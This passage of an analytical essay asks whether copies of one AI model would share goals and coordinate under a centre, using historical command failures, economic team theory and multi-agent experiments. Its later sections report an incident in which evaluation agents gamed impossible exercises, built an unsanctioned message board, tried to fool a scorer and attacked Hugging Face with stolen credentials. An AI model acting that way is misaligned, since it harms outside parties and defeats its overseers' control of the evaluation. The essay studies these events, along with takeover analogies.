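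| Case | Time for a message | Did the agent obey? | Cause at work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frere, 1878–79 | 15 to 18 days by wire and steamer | No | Delay and disloyalty | A war that the Cabinet did not want |
| Mukden, 1931 | Hours at most | No | Disloyalty | The seizure of Manchuria |
| PQ 17, 1942 | Minutes | Yes | Ignorance | 24 of 35 merchant ships lost |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Weeks to Cuba, months to Spain | No | Disloyalty, with delay | A conquest that the king accepted |

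A limited inference seems safe. Fast links remove delay and leave disloyalty and ignorance roughly where they were. They also tempt a centre to overrule people who know more than it does, simply because it now can. PQ 17 is the clearest example, but Headrick notes that the French and British governments were already using the telegraph to interfere in operations during the Crimean War of the 1850s. (Sometimes the centre ought to interfere, and economists have a theory of when to delegate.)

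Premise 1 alone would therefore not have prevented anything like Mukden, but premises 3 and 4, about copies that share and keep the centre's goals, might have. It is harder to argue that a centrally run AI would have avoided a failure like PQ 17, because the messages were already prompt and the officers already loyal. Premise 2 would have helped a little. A centre that could take in everything each ship saw would have known how well the convoy was coping, though it would still have had to guess about the *Tirpitz*.

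Four cases can't show how often each cause is to blame, especially when they were chosen because they separate the causes. They are also famous, and people remember disasters and conquests better than ordinary telegrams that officials obeyed. One British official said after 1857 that the telegraph had "saved India", meaning saved it for the British, and a list of cases like that would make fast links look far more powerful. The cases also differ in much besides the link. Frere and the Kwantung Army were half a century apart and served different governments with different military traditions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a cable. Every agent in the table was also a human who could expect personal glory or disgrace. The cases test premise 1, but they provide almost no evidence about whether copies of one model would behave like Frere or like Broome.

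### Whether weak command protects the invaded

Cortés also casts doubt on the assumption that an empire's poor command used to protect the people it attacked.

Kokotajlo thinks that disunity often didn't stop conquerors. He draws on the cases of Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world quickly with a minuscule share of the world's resources, only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, and very little information at the start, all while "being disunited". Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves during their conquest, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a rival Portuguese commander. Kokotajlo infers that AIs might also be able to take over while competing fiercely with one another. If so, evidence that copies of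 a model come into conflict would be less reassuring than it sounds.

He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After readers pointed to the role of disease, he added a caveat that such conquests may need a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His reply to the charge of cherry-picking is less convincing. He says that the conquistadors did not succeed just a few times among many failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he is counting the empires they attacked rather than the expeditions they sent. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 men, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico.

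Kokotajlo also asks why the local rulers did not exploit the invaders' quarrels, and suggests in passing that the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered. This is a significant concession. Command was weak between Cuba and Mexico, where it made little difference to the fighting. Orders within Cortés's camp took minutes to arrive, and he had destroyed his ships so that his men could not leave. The Aztecs faced a small and fairly well-commanded force, though its nominal superiors were far away and angry.

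In three of the four cases, disobedience made things worse for the people invaded. The governor of Cuba, the British Cabinet and the Japanese cabinet each wanted to hold back, at least at that moment, but a subordinate attacked anyway. Better command would have given the Zulus more time, and perhaps the Chinese too. Whether poor command protects people or exposes them depends on whether the centre or its agents are more aggressive. The weak form of the argument therefore needs evidence about which would be more aggressive in the situation a defender would face, since there are examples of both among empires.

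Divisions within Mexico may also have mattered more than divisions among the Spanish. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Many of these allies had joined him because they resented Aztec rule, and they probably did more to decide the war than Cortés's dealings with Cuba.

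## What the centre can know and when it should delegate

Premise 2 offers a partial remedy for the kind of ignorance that ruined convoy PQ 17, since a centre that processed every report in parallel would soon know whatever any of its copies knew. That works only if the reports contain the useful facts and the centre can use them when they arrive. The centre could also leave the decision to the copy that already has the facts.

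### Knowledge of time and place

The best-known argument that a centre can't know enough comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. Someone who knows about the steamer can use that knowledge only if he makes the decision or the person who makes it consults him.

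Hayek had two reasons for doubting that people on the spot could simply report what they knew to a central board. First, circumstances keep changing, so by the time the board had gathered everyone's knowledge and issued its orders, the steamer would have sailed. This is the delay ratio again, and fast links would reduce it. Second, he thought the reports would leave out what mattered. A planner in 1945 worked from statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine what should be done with them.

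An AI would weaken this second reason. A copy could send the centre its camera footage, correspondence and working notes instead of a monthly total. Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the information might "just conceptually" reach the same result as a market, although he insisted that no mind would ever have it. His planners were committees of people who read slowly, so his argument is somewhat weaker when applied to an AI that reads quickly.

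The argument that the centre lacks local knowledge still has some force when nobody has noticed that a fact matters. A shipper knows that his hold is half empty, but how much this matters depends on whether someone elsewhere has cargo waiting. A copy of the AI in his position must either send everything it sees or guess which facts the centre needs.

Hayek also recognised that the "man on the spot" needs outside information, and he thought prices supplied most of it. If a tin mine closes, users of tin need only learn that tin has become more expensive, and they will use less of it without knowing why. He added that even a single mind in control of everything would need such numbers, because it couldn't work out all the consequences of every small change from scratch. An AI centre could therefore send its copies a list of internal prices for fuel, transport and computing time and let each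 decide what to use. A market gets its prices from people trading on their own account. The centre would have to calculate them, but it could do so from the copies' reports of how much they would use at each price, which are much shorter than reports of everything they see.

### Loyal agents who see different things

Hayek's man on the spot had interests as well as knowledge. To isolate the effect of ignorance, we need a model of agents with no interests of their own. Jacob Marschak set one out in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and developed it with Roy Radner in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In this theory, all members of a team share one objective, so nobody shirks or lies, which makes it the right model for perfectly loyal copies of an AI. Each member sees different facts and follows a rule for acting on them. The theory is used to work out which set of rules gives the best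 expected result, and how much a better flow of information would improve it.

Suppose two copies of the AI run depots on the east and west banks of a river and share one ferry. Each morning each depot has an urgent load with probability one half, independently of the other. The ferry can carry only one load, and if both copies call it, the calls clash and it carries nothing. A mind that saw both depots would deliver a load whenever there was at least one, which is three mornings in four. If the copies can't communicate and each calls the ferry whenever it has a load, they deliver one only when exactly one depot has a load, which is one morning in two. Agreeing in advance that only the eastern copy may call also delivers a load one morning in two, and no other pair of rules does better.

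The copies lose a quarter of a load per morning even though they are all loyal. A single bit sent from east to west, meaning "I have called the ferry", prevents the whole loss. The message is worth sending if it uses less than the equivalent of a quarter of a load.

The content of a message matters too. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. Both the order and the delivery are equally likely to be either of two types. Each agent can honestly report a 50 per cent chance that the order is right. Combining these reports still gives 50 per cent, but naming the two connectors would have shown whether they matched.

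They use the term "reporting loss" for the extra prediction error that such reports cause, and it can be calculated in advance for agents that report their probabilities perfectly. In an experiment with copies of the language model Qwen3.5-27B, the measured loss was close to the calculated one in all nine settings. In another experiment, the task was to match products to orders. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. A more capable centre could not have closed that gap, because the messages lacked the necessary information. But when three sensors with independent errors observed the same machine, the agents' probabilities were enough for an exact answer, provided that the method of combining them didn't count shared evidence more than once.

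### When to let a copy decide

A centre that lacks a local fact can guess, ask for a report, or delegate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what a biased agent will report in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and Wouter Dessein compared asking for a report with delegating in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A simple version of their model shows how much the choice depends on the agent's loyalty.

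An outpost needs x thousand tonnes of grain, where x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The copy there knows x and the centre doesn't. The centre's loss is the square of the difference between the amount sent and x. The copy would like to send x + b, where b is its bias.

If the centre guesses, its best choice is 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the copy always sends b too much, and the loss is b².

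Asking for a report is more complicated, because a biased copy can't give a credible exact figure. If the centre believed whatever number it received, the copy would add b to its true need, and the centre, knowing this, would discount the number. The copy can credibly report only a range. With b = 0.1, it can say only whether x is below or above 0.3, and the centre then sends the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A copy whose outpost needs exactly 0.3 would like to send 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. If the need is smaller, the copy prefers 0.15, and if it is larger, the copy prefers 0.65, so it never gains by lying about the range.

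In general the copy can distinguish at most N ranges, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The centre's expected loss is then

loss with a report = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

| Bias b | Guess | Ask for a report | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At b = 0.3, N is 1, so the report is worthless and the centre does slightly better to keep control. But whenever the report conveys any information, the centre does better to delegate than to ask. With two ranges, for instance, the centre's loss is 1/48 + b² if it relies on the report and only b² if it delegates. A mildly disloyal agent who knows the facts therefore makes better decisions than a centre that relies on what he chooses to tell it.

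When the copy at the outpost has no bias, asking it for a report and delegating to it give equally good results, so the choice depends on practical matters. If the outpost's need changes while the report and the order are travelling, the order will be out of date, but the copy can act on the latest figure. Limited bandwidth also favours delegating. If a loyal copy could send only one bit, to say whether x was above or below 0.5, the centre would be left with a loss of 1/48, or about 0.021. Ten bits would reduce this to less than a ten-millionth, so bandwidth hardly matters when the copy is reporting a single number, but it matters much more when the copy has to describe a harbour full of ships.

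Shared goals would help an AI mainly by making it safe to let its copies make decisions. Whenever the trading companies considered letting an employee use his own judgement, they had to weigh the risk that he would misuse that freedom. A centre that could be sure its copies shared its goals would not have that reason to restrict them.

The calculation treats each decision on its own, but the two depots needed a message or an order because their decisions affected each other. A centre should keep the decisions that depend mostly on how the copies' actions fit together, and delegate those that depend mostly on local facts. The calculation also assumes that the centre knows b. If the centre delegates because it believes b is 0 when b is really 0.5, its expected loss is 0.25, three times the loss from guessing.

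### How teams of AI agents perform

Patel expects AI firms to escape most of this. In *What fully automated firms will look like* he writes that the tacit knowledge of millions of copies would be "perfectly preserved, shared, and given due consideration". Software can preserve and share knowledge easily, but considering it takes computation. Suppose a million copies each take in 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and the centre is one copy whose context holds a million tokens. The centre could read one in every 100,000 of that day's tokens.

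Patel would spend more on the centre, perhaps $100 billion a year for a firm like Google. That would pay for a great many copies to read the reports in parallel, but each would have only its own share of the information, and they would have to share their findings. The centre would itself be a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Patel also suggests training the new knowledge into the weights, which could avoid some of this communication, but the centre would still have to wait for the training.

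Nobody can yet test a firm like Patel's, but researchers have tested smaller teams of weaker agents, which mostly communicate in text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked independently and a final step combined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work, much like the centre in this argument. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth had an orchestrator but also let the other agents talk directly to each other to some extent. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

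Teams did best at financial analysis. One agent could read the regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined the results. Dividing the work this way raised the average success rate from 34.9 per cent for a single agent to 63.1 per cent.

Teams of agents did worst at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time. The four kinds of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse, and the kind with a plain orchestrator succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, laid out the stone and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team made little difference on average.

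The fixed budget may make teams look worse than they would in practice. Each trial averaged about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, and every message between agents used some of them. A rich AI firm could buy more. The most robust pattern in the data is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a success rate of about 45 per cent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar result, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched teams at much lower cost. As models improve, teams may be worthwhile for fewer tasks. But an empire posts people abroad because the work is there, not because a group thinks better than one person.

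Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in the same team on a web-browsing test. For all three companies' models, strong agents under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak agents under a strong one. If that held more widely, Patel's firm might do better to spend its money on the copies in the field than on an enormous central model.

In the financial analysis and wall-building experiments, a single agent doing all the work could have seen everything. Other experiments hide part of the information from each agent, which is closer to the position of distant outposts. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model half of a problem each and let them talk. They compared the pair with a single copy that had the whole problem, using 32 tasks that a single copy could usually solve. The weakest models of the 11 tested succeeded about half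 as often in pairs as alone. Stronger models lost less, but even the best did worse in pairs. In the failed conversations, copies stated facts that neither had seen, didn't ask for information they lacked, committed to an answer before combining the two halves, or accepted the other's answer without checking it.

Larger teams did worse. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split data among 2 to 100 agents running the same model and set them 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. It scored the share of agents that ended up with the complete answer, and even the best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged only 36.9 per cent. On the simplest tasks it still scored above 40 per cent with 100 agents, but on tasks where any agent might need data from any other, success fell to zero at 50 agents. The agents often collected most of the information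 and then failed to put it together. The scoring was strict, since in a centrally run system only the centre needs the complete answer. The teams also had to organise themselves.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to a centre with outposts. It used legal, financial, medical and software problems, each with a minimal set of facts that together settled the answer. In the main comparison, a coordinator questioned the other agents one at a time and then decided. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread among the agents than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in source documents instead of being given them.

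This second drop is an example of Hayek's problem. The agent had the contract and the same goal as the coordinator, but it didn't pick out the clause that mattered. The first figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when it had all the facts. That selection favours the single model.

### Which losses better models could remove

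The experimenters disagree about how much of this will last. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri et al. (2025) found 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of teams built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. These included unclear roles, agents that ignored one another and answers that nobody checked properly. They concluded, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models would not be enough without better organisation, just as capable people can fail in a badly designed firm.

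Later evidence makes the inattention look easier to fix than that. Sun and colleagues found that the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. They also recovered a substantial part of it by adding a few instructions, such as telling each copy to ask for missing facts and to recompute the answer before accepting it. Park and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depended only on the final decision, and the agents learned to question one another more thoroughly. The extra participation brought more of the important facts into the discussion on one set of financial documents, but not on another set that the agents hadn't trained on.

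More thinking time can also help. Chu and Shen sent one copy a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked it to look one up. It got 22 of 25 answers right with a small reasoning allowance and all 25 with one eight times as large. A centre with plenty of computing power could get this improvement, although the extra reasoning takes time.

Cemri et al. still have a point about organisation. The agents in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) could consult a stronger model, but the most common errors in failed runs were still ignored input and faulty checking. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies kinds of failure that arise only when agents have separate principals or private information. Copies that really served one centre would avoid the kinds that come from separate principals, but they would still have private information.

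Some losses would remain even for perfect reasoners. Sun and colleagues prove that a pair with split information can't beat the best possible decision-maker who has all of it, but the proof allows the pair to do equally well. If messages were free, instant and unlimited, two loyal copies could tell each other everything and lose nothing. The remaining losses therefore come from limits on the messages. A report that leaves out a necessary fact will mislead even the best reader. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) compares cases where a planner can rely on its agents' reports with cases where it does better to check the source records, which takes extra work.

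Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange their internal numerical states directly instead of writing to each other, as Patel also imagines. Messages could then carry much more information, but that would not let a copy predict which of its observations the centre will later need.

If each of the table's 1,024 entries is a yes or a no, and the copy that holds the table has not been told which one the centre will want, it must send roughly 1,000 bits to be reliable. If the centre asks first, the question takes 10 bits and the answer takes one. In Chu and Shen's experiment with smaller tables and a tight limit on message length, asking first gave the right answer every time, while sending the entries unasked did so in 74 cases out of 100. A more compact way of writing the table removed the difference, so asking first matters only when the link is too narrow for the whole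 table.

Asking also means waiting for the question to arrive and the answer to return. The wait is trivial between nearby computers, but over long enough distances it is significant even at the speed of light. A centre can avoid the wait by having its copies send everything in advance, if the link can carry it all, or by letting them decide without asking.

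## Whether copies of one model work for one goal

The two depot copies lost a quarter of a load each morning even though they had the same goal. Copies of one model can also have different goals, because a copy's goals depend on its instructions as well as its weights, and the same instruction can give two copies opposing goals. This contradicts premise 3, that all the copies in a centrally run AI would have the same goal because they have the same weights.

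### Goals that mention their holder

Suppose the depots' owner tells each copy to get as many loads as possible across the river from its own depot. The copies have identical weights and received the same instruction, but "its own depot" means the east bank for one and the west bank for the other. When both have a load waiting, they compete for the ferry because neither advances its goal by giving way. If the owner had told them to get as many loads as possible across the river from either depot, whose load went first would not have mattered to either copy's goal.

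The first instruction creates a self-referring goal, meaning one that mentions its holder. Other examples are "maximise my score", "finish my task" and "keep myself running". Two clerks in Calcutta who each wanted to be governor had the same self-referring goal, and it made them rivals.

Developers can easily create such goals by accident, because they usually give each copy a separate task and score it separately. A model trained this way might learn to care about its own run, about every run, or about what its developers would approve of, and developers may not be able to tell which from its scores alone. Shulman's ruler, who tests one emulation before copying it into an army, would have to check that it was loyal to the cause and not to its own survival or promotion.

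### A dilemma between two exact copies

Self-referring goals don't always prevent cooperation, and exact copies may have a special reason to cooperate. A two-player version of the public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation, illustrates the argument. Two copies receive 10 points each and can't communicate. Each either keeps its points or puts them all into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent, and the copies share it equally. The table gives the first copy's points.

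| First copy's choice | Second copy contributes | Second copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 16 | 8 |
| Keep | 18 | 10 |

If both copies want the largest total, each should contribute, because a contribution adds 6 points whatever the other copy does. The total is 20 points if neither contributes, 26 if one does and 32 if both do. But if each copy wants the most points for itself, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by not contributing, whatever the other does. Yet if neither contributes, each gets 10 points instead of the 16 it would get if both did.

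The case for contributing starts from their similarity. The copies have the same weights and the same instructions, so they will very probably reach the same answer. A copy that decides to contribute therefore has good evidence that the other is contributing too. If p is the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, the first copy can expect

contribute: 16p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 8p

keep: 10p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 8p

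By this method, contributing is the better choice whenever p is above 0.625. Philosophers call the method evidential decision theory because it favours the act that would be the best news about the outcome.

Causal decision theorists reply that a choice should be judged by what it causes. The copies decide separately, so neither can affect the other's choice, and keeping is worth 2 points more in both columns of the table. To them, contributing because it is a sign that the other copy will contribute is like avoiding the doctor because people who visit doctors tend to be ill. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis held that keeping is rational however closely the two players resemble each other. Defenders of contributing point out that two copies who accept Lewis's argument get 10 points each, while two who reject it get 16. A causal theorist can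 accept this but say it shows only that it is good to have a copy that contributes. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so a builder can't assume that a capable model will choose to cooperate.

Models generate text with some randomness, so two exact copies may choose differently, but they have the same probability of contributing. If that probability is r, each can expect 10 + 6r points, so the evidential argument still favours making r as high as possible.

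Different contexts do more damage. One copy may have seen the other keep its points in an earlier round, or may know that this round is the last. Its own decision then tells it less about the other's, and once p falls below 0.625, even an evidential reasoner keeps its points. (A long run of different experiences may also change what a copy wants, which is the separate problem of drift.)

The copies' positions may differ as well. Suppose one has an hour of computing time left and another has a week, and the first could help the second by giving up its own run. The second has no matching sacrifice to make, so the first can't treat its own decision to help as evidence that it will be helped in return. It could reason that it might just as easily have been the other copy, and that a rule of helping would benefit the copies on average, but following that rule would leave it worse off in its actual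 position. A centre that posts copies to different places deliberately puts them in different positions, so the simple argument from similarity would rarely apply.

### What a copy counts as itself

The argument so far has taken "my points" to mean the points of one running copy. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) questions whether that is the right unit. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. It can count as one organism or as 47,000, depending on why someone is counting. An AI's self could similarly be a single conversation or run, the weights, a family of successive models with the same name, or the character a model displays, meaning its fairly stable personality. Kulveit thinks the same weights can support several characters, and that with enough training data a developer could probably move one character to a different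 model.

A copy's choice in the game depends on what it identifies with. A copy that identifies with its own run prefers 18 points to 16. If it identifies with its weights, it counts the other copy's points as its own and wants the total of 32. If it identifies with a character, it could have different goals from copies of the same model that play other parts, and could share a goal with a different model that plays the same part.

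Kulveit invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the right hand fence against the left. A real fight is hard because the reader knows too much about what each hand will do. He uses this to question safety plans that set AI systems against one another. The comparison is imperfect because two hands share one brain, whereas two copies don't share their contexts. Kulveit also suggests that similar systems could coordinate without messages if each treated its own expectations as evidence about the others, a looser form of the evidential argument. He says the essay is meant to improve intuitions, and it relies on analogies and on stories written by ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish which self any current model identifies with.

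The same uncertainty is a problem in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that before anyone can be held responsible for harm done by an AI, someone must establish which AI did it. That is difficult when AIs can copy, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several instances of more than one model.

### Experiments in which models face themselves

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models behave differently when told they are playing against themselves. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, all now old models, played a 20-round version of the public goods game in which each player could contribute from 0 to 10 points per round. The researchers told some models to put collective welfare first and some to maximise their own payoff, and gave others only the rules. In half the games they told each model that it faced "another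 AI agent", and in the other half they gave the opponent the model's own name.

In the first two experiments, that name was false. GPT-4o was actually playing Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3, for 100 games in each combination of instructions. The results therefore measure how a model responds to what it is told about its opponent. In the first experiment, naming the model raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points a round when both players had the selfish instruction, and lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both had the cooperative instruction.

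The rise fits the evidential argument, since a selfish player that expects its partner to think the same way has some reason to contribute. The fall is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that the cooperative models may have become wary of defection, but are unsure because the models seldom mentioned in their reasoning that they were facing themselves.

Much of the effect may also have come from how the researchers presented the game. They repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. Sonnet 4's responses sometimes treated this as suspicious, and in one game they included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder". In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning. The change for two selfish players then shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points.

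The third experiment used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instruction for 50 games in each condition. With the cooperative instruction, copies of Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points a round more when they were told they were facing themselves, and copies of Llama 4 gave as much as 1.5 more. The selfish instruction produced no consistent pattern. Qwen3 gave as much as 2.5 points more when told the others were copies, Llama 4 gave less, and Sonnet 4 did not change significantly. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instruction, and only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

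When given only the rules, the four copies of Llama 4 were contributing almost nothing by the end of the game, whether or not they knew who the others were. They tried to free-ride on one another despite having identical weights. More reasoning may not help either, since Long and Teplica cite a similar study in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often defected while simpler models mostly cooperated.

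These were small games with nothing real at stake, and the players couldn't talk to each other. The researchers also told the models who they were facing, whereas copies in real use might have to work that out. Earlier studies give conflicting results on whether models can recognise their own writing.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own exercise. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a software service they all used.

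From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

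Nobody had appointed a centre, since the agents were not meant to communicate at all. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so some agents worked alongside others with different weights.

Each agent's task was to pass its own exercise, which looks like a self-referring goal. Even so, most agents shared what they found, often with no clear benefit to their own exercise. Wijk and colleagues didn't see agents trying to free-ride, although the public goods game would lead one to expect them to take information from the board and give little back.

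One reason is that sharing took little effort and many of the agents needed the same thing. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises without solving them. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted their answers at once. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get round a check that didn't exist, and having so many similar agents did not correct the mistake.

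The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants who joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The agents labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group, with some participants counted under more than one motive. If those labels are roughly right, most joined because the attack seemed likely to serve an aim they each already had.

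### Coordinators and a successor

The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. It concluded that the exercise was impossible, and on the evening of 8 July it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The next morning a new agent arrived with the same exercise and a much larger remaining budget. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent it notes on the work so far. The newcomer, which became known as PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name), thought of the founder as its predecessor and decided to thank it. An outgoing governor would also have left papers for his successor, but these two agents were probably copies of one model, so the notes could give the newcomer much of what set the founder apart from it.

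PHASEONE[big] soon became the board's main organiser. It decided that "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it issued about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Many recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to PHASEONE[big].

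The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. An agent called JAN183411 made a technical breakthrough on the afternoon of 11 July and quickly became an important coordinator. It and another agent, LILY, divided the participants among parts of the attack. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work, but seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look for a link between Hugging Face and the exercises found none. Leadership went to agents that had plenty of budget, useful knowledge or a recent success, and shifted as the work changed.

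The agents also invented rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared systems, and they named an owner for some jobs. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't answer, agent D considered whether breaking that rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one objected. B later returned and thanked D.

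At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

Being alike probably did make communication easier. The agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar AIs working on the same or similar exercises. That lends some support to Patel's hope for firms without miscommunication, though the overwritten work shows that agents don't always respect messages they understand.

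Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process ended their runs. They included all of the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The effect of losing the coordinators is hard to judge, because many of the agents they led stopped too and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

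### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash the run of the agent that carried them out, or keep it from finishing its exercise. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer for these experiments.

One agent, 53927, agreed to try something that might crash its run and promised to report back, but it never did, and its transcript ends just after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its exercise, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A said its "gut" was against throwing away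 its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead.

The recruiter's argument depended on the false belief about the scorer. Many volunteers thought that seeing their answers improperly had already disqualified them, so they believed they were giving up very little. But they could have passed by submitting those answers.

Even given what the volunteers believed, sacrificing their runs made sense only if they cared about more than their own scores. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that ruining its run would give 300 others a 10 per cent chance of a method that works. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 30, so it would volunteer if it counted every pass equally but not if it counted only its own. Unless the volunteers put their own chances at exactly zero, they were either giving some weight to the others' success or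 doing what the board asked. Their recorded reasoning contains signs of both, including references to altruism and the remark "We should obey collective."

Others put their own exercise first. Agent 49903 had the idea of leaving behind a small program that would report to the board what happened when an agent's finished work was scored. Several agents near the end of their runs tried it at some risk to themselves. When 49903's own turn came, it judged that the danger to its exercise outweighed the value of the information and deleted its program minutes before submitting. A few agents offered help only in return for help. A population made up mostly of copies thus contained some agents that acted as if they shared a goal and others that looked after themselves.

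### Vetoes, refusals and silence

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. Roughly 500 agents on the board never joined, but they can't all be counted as objectors, because many were not active at the right time.

At least one agent refused outright, after deciding that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account and asked the board to approve or veto the plan. It dropped the idea after an equal with no formal authority over it vetoed the plan as a way of manipulating a person.

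More often an agent noticed the problem and carried on. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate in these runs, but training may have encouraged it. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and some may have taken requests on the board as instructions. According to OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, the internal model's agents had been trained while an earlier, unintended message board existed. In May, an agent in a training run had left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. If sharing on that board helped agents to score well, training may have reinforced the habit. Copies of a model trained differently might not cooperate in the same way, even though they too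 would have identical weights.

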